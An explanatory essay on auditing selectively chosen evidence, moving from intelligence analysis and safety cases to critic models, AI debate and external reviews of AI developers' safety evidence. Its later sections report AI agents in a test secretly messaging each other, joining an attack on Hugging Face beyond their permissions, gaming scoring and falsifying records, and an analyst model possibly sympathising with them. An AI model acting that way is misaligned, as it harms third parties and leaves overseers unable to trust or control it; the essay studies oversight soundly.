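| Nine of the ten reports are passes | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The letter calls the reports typical | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| All ten come from the manufacturer's laboratory | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Number of conflicts | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

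The letter fits every hypothesis, so the auditor can delete it. The other two items are evidence against a random draw, but if the evaluator chose the reports, neither helps decide whether the claim is true. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the dossier. A model that considered only "true" and "false" might have counted the nine passes in favor of the claim and stopped there.

The word "conflicts" covers very different degrees of conflict. If 15 of the 20 tests were passes, a random draw would contain exactly nine passes about 14% of the time. If the manufacturer ran 12 of the tests, a random draw would consist entirely of its reports about once in 2,800 draws. Heuer suggests that analysts can put probabilities in the cells instead of words. If the items are independent under each hypothesis, the auditor can then apply Bayes' rule by multiplying together the numbers in each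 column and that hypothesis's prior probability, then rescaling the results.

#### When the hypothesis is deception

Heuer warns against rejecting deception just because there is no evidence of it, since a good deception leaves little. An auditor should not rule out deliberate selection just because the dossier doesn't look selected. But the analysts who studied Iraq took this reasoning too far. According to the WMD Commission, they began to treat the absence of evidence of weapons as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding them. When images from 2001 contradicted Curveball, they attributed that to deception too.

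The analyst can avoid both errors by asking how likely the absence of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose an inspection misses hidden weapons 90% of the time and always finds nothing when there are none. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of hidden weapons by 0.9. As Heuer points out, one clean inspection barely changes the odds, but it can never raise them. Ten independent clean inspections multiply the odds by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

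#### A trial with working analysts

Heuer calls his method proven, and both American and British government manuals recommend it. Dhami and colleagues tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Trainers taught the method to a randomly chosen half of the analysts in a half-day session and told them to use it. The rest had no training in it and could work as they liked.

The analysts had to identify the tribe of a captured man. Four fictional tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as his language, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact described. Bayes' rule gives the third tribe a probability of 46% and the largest tribe 31%, assuming the facts are independent.

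| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave a conclusion that matched their earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

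Training made analysts far more likely to check their conclusions but hardly changed how many were right. The method has no step for prior probabilities, which may explain why so few trained analysts used the population figures. Only five followed the instruction to rely solely on evidence against each hypothesis, and most added up the evidence on both sides.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a companion paper on the same analysts, found that the trained group gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities.

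The trial was small. The difference in correct answers was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −24 to +29, so a large benefit and a large harm are both possible. The analysts had half a day's training, and the method as they used it may be worse than the method as Heuer designed it. One could also object that real intelligence problems, unlike the one in the trial, don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should do better on a neat problem than on a murky one.

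Defenders have other reasons to value the method. Heuer's chapter presents the matrix as an audit trail and leaves the decision to the analyst, treating the count of conflicts as only a rough ranking. He later argued that the method helps groups understand where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. In an earlier study they cite, nine three-person groups used a collaborative version, and all still showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

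The audit trail is probably the most useful part for checking a model. An auditor can ask the model for the probability in each cell separately, much as Fox and colleagues' judge checked one fact at a time, and then multiply the probabilities in ordinary software. If the result differs from the model's own verdict, the auditor can look for the factor that the matrix left out. The auditor has to include prior probabilities explicitly to avoid repeating the trained group's mistake.

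### Doubts in safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of such an argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called *eliminative argumentation*, in which confidence comes from finding defeaters and removing them. They distinguish three kinds, shown here for the running example:

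- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as an accident record that mentions five failed tests.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. One of the passes might be a forgery.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. All ten reports may be accurate and still not represent the 20.

Selection therefore belongs to the last kind, which an auditor cannot remove by checking the ten reports again.

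Goodenough and his co-authors express confidence as the number of doubts ("defeaters") removed out of the number identified. If the auditor confirms that the nine passes are genuine but hasn't dealt with the other two doubts, confidence is 1|3. They do not treat this as a probability of one-third, since some doubts may matter much more than others. The count also depends on how hard someone looked. An auditor who removes all three doubts she thought of gets 3|3, while one who removes nine of ten gets 9|10, even though the second argument may be much better tested.

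Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks safety analysis should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

Britain's Nimrod Review (2009) offers some support for this. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The contractor also presented the work as finished when roughly 40% of the hazards it had identified were still open.

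Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Others have tried to build the search for faults into the argument itself. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, for example, requires engineers to look for defeaters and record how they dealt with each. This answers part of Leveson's objection, but an engineer who wants approval may still record only the doubts that are easy to remove, so someone else has to be able to add to the list.

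### A critic with the opposite brief

An auditor can give that job to a second AI model. The first model has concluded that the product meets the 80% standard, and the second receives the same dossier with instructions to show that it doesn't. If the second model has only the dossier, it can point out that ten reports are missing but not what they contain. It should therefore also be able to search the pool, under the access arrangements described earlier. The auditor can set it up as follows:

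1. Give the critic the question, the dossier, the first model's verdict and a way to search the pool.
2. Require it to identify the document and passage behind every objection.
3. Keep a record of its searches, including those that found nothing.
4. Check each passage, then give the verified ones to the first model or to a separate judge, with a note that the critic looked for adverse evidence.
5. Give another model the same right to search for evidence in favor of the product.

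The last step matters because a critic also selects its evidence. In Naphade's study, models abandoned their initial answer on more than 60% of questions when given only documents against it, so a critic could probably overturn many correct verdicts. The search record shows how many documents the critic passed over to find its objections.

If a critic finds no serious objection, that is some evidence for the verdict, but how much depends on how well the critic detects problems. Suppose it reports a serious objection for 60% of unsound products and, mistakenly, for 20% of sound ones. An objection then triples the odds that the product is unsound (0.6/0.2), while finding nothing only halves them (0.4/0.8). An auditor can measure these rates by running the critic on dossiers whose answers are known, including some that are complete and sound.

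#### Experiments with debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. Earlier theory had suggested that senders with opposing interests can make up for a receiver's lack of scepticism. Two experiments from 2024 tested the proposal with language models.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about long stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story but saw the debaters' quotations, marked to show which ones really appeared in it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. Training or selecting debaters to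 be more persuasive made judges more accurate, which suggests that in this setting the truth was easier to argue for.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an answer assigned at random. Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

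This is consistent with the argument for giving a critic access to the pool. In both experiments, debate helped most clearly when it gave the judge material the judge had not seen. But Khan's debaters had the full text of the story. If an evaluator had removed the decisive page before either debater read it, neither could have quoted it.

In a later study of harder cases, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 on which many already held strong views. Judges who heard two opposed AI advisers were about 10% more accurate overall than those who heard one, but the benefit was smaller for people who began with sceptical views.

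A debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their result is a mathematical proof under stated conditions, including that the correct argument does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates.

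### What critics miss

A critic can question only the assumptions it can name. Heuer makes the same point about listing hypotheses, the first step of his method. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can choose a hypothesis that isn't on the list. The WMD Commission recommended contrarian teams "licensed to be troublesome", but it doubted that considering Iraq's politics would have changed the agencies' answer. Regional specialists did not imagine that Saddam Hussein would destroy his weapons and keep obstructing inspectors. He wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong, and his behavior makes sense once somebody suggests that combination.

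An auditor can keep a list of common assumptions about selection, dates, definitions and sources, so that the critic doesn't have to come up with them each time. Adding a "none of these" column to the matrix also helps, because it stops the probabilities of the listed hypotheses from adding up to 100%. The auditor still has to guess how much probability to put in that column.

Several critics may also overlook the same thing. The commission observed that the problem with Iraq was less that analysts lacked shared information than that most of them thought alike. The dissenting views came from particular agencies, including the State Department's intelligence bureau, and were at least somewhat closer to the truth. Agreement among models can be equally weak evidence, as it was when Xu's panel confidently rejected the claim about face masks.

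Models from one company may share training data and methods, and therefore errors. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, it used the previous version, Opus 4.7, as the judge of how well the new model followed the company's principles, and acknowledged that the scores might reflect the older model's biases. Anthropic tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labeled as Claude's. That test would detect favoritism, but not mistakes the two models share, since those can occur however the work is labeled.

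Using another company's model to check a conclusion helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors across companies.

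A critic is less useful when it misses the same flaws as the model it checks. Suppose that a model and its critic each miss 30% of the flaws in a set of dossiers. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the flaws get past both. If the critic misses 80% of the flaws that the first model missed, 24% get past both. An auditor can estimate how much the errors overlap by planting known flaws in test dossiers, keeping the ones that the first model overlooks, and counting how many of those the critic finds. A person with experience of the product should write some of the flaws, since those written by a model may be the kind that models notice.

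## AI reviews of safety evidence chosen by developers

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models and decide which results outsiders see. In July 2026 Anthropic had one of its models check whether a draft safety assessment left out anything important. Days later, outside researchers began using an OpenAI model to read the records of a serious incident at OpenAI. An auditor of either review would want to know who chose the inputs, the question and the reviewer, what the reviewer couldn't access, and how anyone tested whether the material was complete.

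### Claude's review of a draft system card

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how the company tested its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". The assessment covers alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example by not misleading users or working around safeguards. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts, generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and used automated tools to screen 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers.

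Anthropic gave a near-final draft for review to Claude Mythos 5, which is also an Anthropic model but not the one under review. The company told Mythos 5 to avoid reading any discussion of previous reviews, so it had run such reviews before.

Mythos 5 was prompted to compare the draft with internal discussions. It had to judge whether the draft contained material misrepresentations, excluded important concerns or fell short in another important way, while ignoring typos and minor mistakes. It could read many of the company's channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic, these included the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment. Mythos 5 could also direct other AI agents to look into particular points.

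Anthropic said it did not want to publish competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims it could not yet stand behind with reasonable confidence. Otherwise it wanted to be as transparent as possible, and to publish nothing false or importantly misleading. It asked Mythos 5 to write a short summary of its opinion for the company to publish within the same limits. The card includes the prompt and the summary but no fuller review.

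Mythos 5 called the section "honest and often self-critical" and found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked. It named two main shortfalls:

- The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that it can pass their claims on to users without verifying them.
- The draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

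Mythos 5 also found inconsistent references to different versions of the model, and places where the summary didn't match the sections it summarized. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft. It also plans to test models in groups and to develop new measures of overconfidence. The section does not list the revisions, so readers can't tell how extensive they were. The published card lists overconfident claims followed by retractions first among internal users' complaints, but gives no figures.

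#### What the comparison could find

Anthropic chose the draft, the channels, the question and the reviewer, and decided what to publish. It describes the review as an "experimental source of additional assurance", which is modest and fair. Mythos 5 started from internal records and checked the draft against them, which is the right direction for finding omissions. It found two that Anthropic agreed were worth fixing.

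The comparison could reveal only what somebody had already noticed. Slack messages are a selection from the evidence, because staff discuss the transcripts that they or their software picked out. If Opus 5 had a fault that none of the tests exposed, the draft would match the Slack messages and both would be wrong. The prompt did not ask Mythos 5 to check the transcripts for anything the discussion had missed.

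The rule against unsupported claims could also hide a problem, because early evidence of a fault is often unsupported and a company can leave it out without saying anything false. The summary does include the warning about unverified claims from other agents, and it describes the measurements as preliminary. But someone outside Anthropic can't tell whether Mythos 5 left out other warnings because they were unsupported.

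Anthropic could have used Fox and colleagues' method to make the comparison more systematic, with one model listing every concern in the channels and another checking the draft for each. It could then have published how many concerns it had included, how many it had withheld for confidentiality, and how many it had missed.

The company could also delete known concerns from copies of the draft and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer finds 40% of these planted omissions, then finding two real ones would suggest that the draft had about five, with three still undiscovered. Without an estimate of the reviewer's detection rate, it is hard to say whether finding two omissions is reassuring.

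### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

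OpenAI asked for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, produced it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

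OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behavior?

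The first six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

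These limits affected what the report could explain. In answer to the seventh question, the team found that many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way (an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs), which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's training may also have contributed, but the team could not investigate that, so a reader who takes the report as a complete account of the causes could blame the test too much. The team also could not say how unusual the incident was, although OpenAI had stated publicly that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

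The team could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had since shut it down and said that its own researchers could no longer access it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data, and it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

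OpenAI and the team originally planned a two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, then about 200 more when the team asked. It selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The team also received a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

The team used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. It picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If no transcripts were missing, it should have found the author of every message.

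| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Authors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the break-in | Not yet checked |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The earlier set, plus all that matched a search for the message board's address | 99 of 100 messages |

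Three out of 15 is a rough estimate, since the true share could have been from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched the same 15 messages more thoroughly and found six authors. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. Most of the activity was therefore missing from the transcripts behind the first two drafts.

On 3 August, before the second visit, the team proposed collecting a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with what it had already supplied, because assembling the rest would take much more time. The team agreed, provided the report described the gap. The draft of 7 August warned that the team might be missing important events. Five days later, OpenAI sent its own estimate of the missing share and invited the team back to read a fuller set.

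The new transcripts changed the report considerably. They showed who had written and read each message, which let the team reconstruct projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. The team also found that agents had falsified small parts of some of the records.

For the final set, the team found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 randomly drawn messages and a definite or likely author for six more. With one message unmatched in a sample of that size, about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. Many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

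The check also depends on how well the message board represents the incident. OpenAI made the copy of the board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. The company estimated that the copied part held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages on the system that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully. An agent that never used the main board could have been missing from the transcripts without lowering the score of 99 out of 100.

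#### The model that read the transcripts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for the three-person team to read in six days. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and read selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided free computing credits for the work, which the team estimated were worth about $400,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues raise three concerns about using it:

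- **Mistakes.** Sol left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team did not notice some of its errors for a while and expects that others remain.
- **Sympathy for the agents.** Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.
- **Deception.** The team could not rule out that Sol had lied. It saw no specific case but was not confident that it would have recognized one.

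One example shows how Sol's sympathy could affect the findings. An agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described the code in a way that made it look harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first review may have *overstated* the problem, because the attacker had permission from the other agents on the message board.

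The team should be least confident in Sol's results when it reported finding little or nothing. For example, Sol searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and returned ten cases. Between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents raised the alarm. A person can read ten passages and discard the false ones, but finding any cases Sol missed would mean reading transcripts it had passed over. If 1% of the transcripts contained a missed case, someone would have to read about 270 randomly chosen transcripts in full to have a 95% chance of finding one.

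The team could have tested Sol with less work by planting passages in which an agent considers reporting the attack and counting how many Sol found. It could also have given a sample of transcripts to a model from another company. That would have removed the suspicion that Sol was protecting copies of itself, but it would not have caught mistakes that different companies' models share.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. They also think an investigation on this scale would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims seem right, so a longer visit would have improved the report in a way that better prompts could not.

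### Could the investigation be independent?

The agreement let METR and Redwood describe its general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning in more than 100 places. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotes, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team also made edits in response to OpenAI's suggestions about structure, emphasis and tone.

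According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text. METR had made the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement makes the redactions much less worrying for a reader who trusts the reviewers. But the reviewers can give this assurance only about material they read before the company removed it, not about documents they never received.

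Critics thought the terms too restrictive for the report to count as independent. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader objected to the small team, the short period, the fixed list of questions and the lack of access to the main model. The same reader warned that using Sol as the analyst would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. Another argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could punish an unwelcome report by refusing access next time. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it.

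Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that they considered how a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their claims and conclusions.

The argument for accepting limited access is that readers would otherwise have had only the company's account. OpenAI published its own account of the incident the same day. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, that account contains essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words, which the outside report quotes at length. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to release this much detail. Another LessWrong reader, who also wanted a more thorough investigation, considered the outside report much better than a company's account alone.

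The history of the transcripts supports that view. An outside team found that the first records were badly incomplete, and OpenAI supplied better ones. But the critics are right that OpenAI could have refused, and that the team had no power to insist. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did on the message board that week, but it provides little evidence about how OpenAI's decisions allowed it, because the terms put most of those decisions out of scope.

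### Reviewers who see the redacted text

METR had much less freedom in its early work with developers. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It did the work under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had set guidelines on which kinds were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

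METR (2025) took a different approach in a pilot with Anthropic the same year. It received the full text of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, which assessed the danger of the company's AI models working against its interests. Anthropic had removed some passages from the public version, and METR commented on these redactions so that readers had an outside opinion on whether they mattered. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

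METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The draft was useful because the team knew the evidence well and its job was to criticize the report. It would have given METR a list of doubts to check against the published text. But Anthropic decided which internal materials to share, and METR could not independently verify everything the staff told it. The arrangement is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception by the developer.

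METR has since examined redactions more systematically. For a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages withheld from the public, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but no longer have to rely only on the company that made the redactions.

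### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators still commonly rely on short visits and selected documents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that these evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose a classification of access so that developers and evaluators can at least describe what access an evaluator had.

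METR wants developers to systematically log misbehavior by AI agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. In October 2026, METR also proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

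Anthropic has accepted terms close to these. On 15 October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. People who work inside a developer this way are now called *embedded evaluators*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three levels of access.

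| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator.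 Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Employee-level access could remove much of the problem with selected inputs. At OpenAI, the team had to work out which records were missing and then ask for them. An evaluator who can search internal systems can draw transcripts at random, or start from a log of incidents and check whether the company's report mentions each one. If a fault appears only in an excluded category, such as conversations with customers, METR may still have to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

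Commercial ties can also affect independence. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October, Anthropic was describing its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded evaluators.

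Outsiders have also begun to test the systems that produce the evidence. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the software OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary (2026). If the software misses an incident, OpenAI's staff may never learn of it. In that case, a model reviewing the company's internal discussions would not find the incident, and neither would an evaluator reading its incident log.
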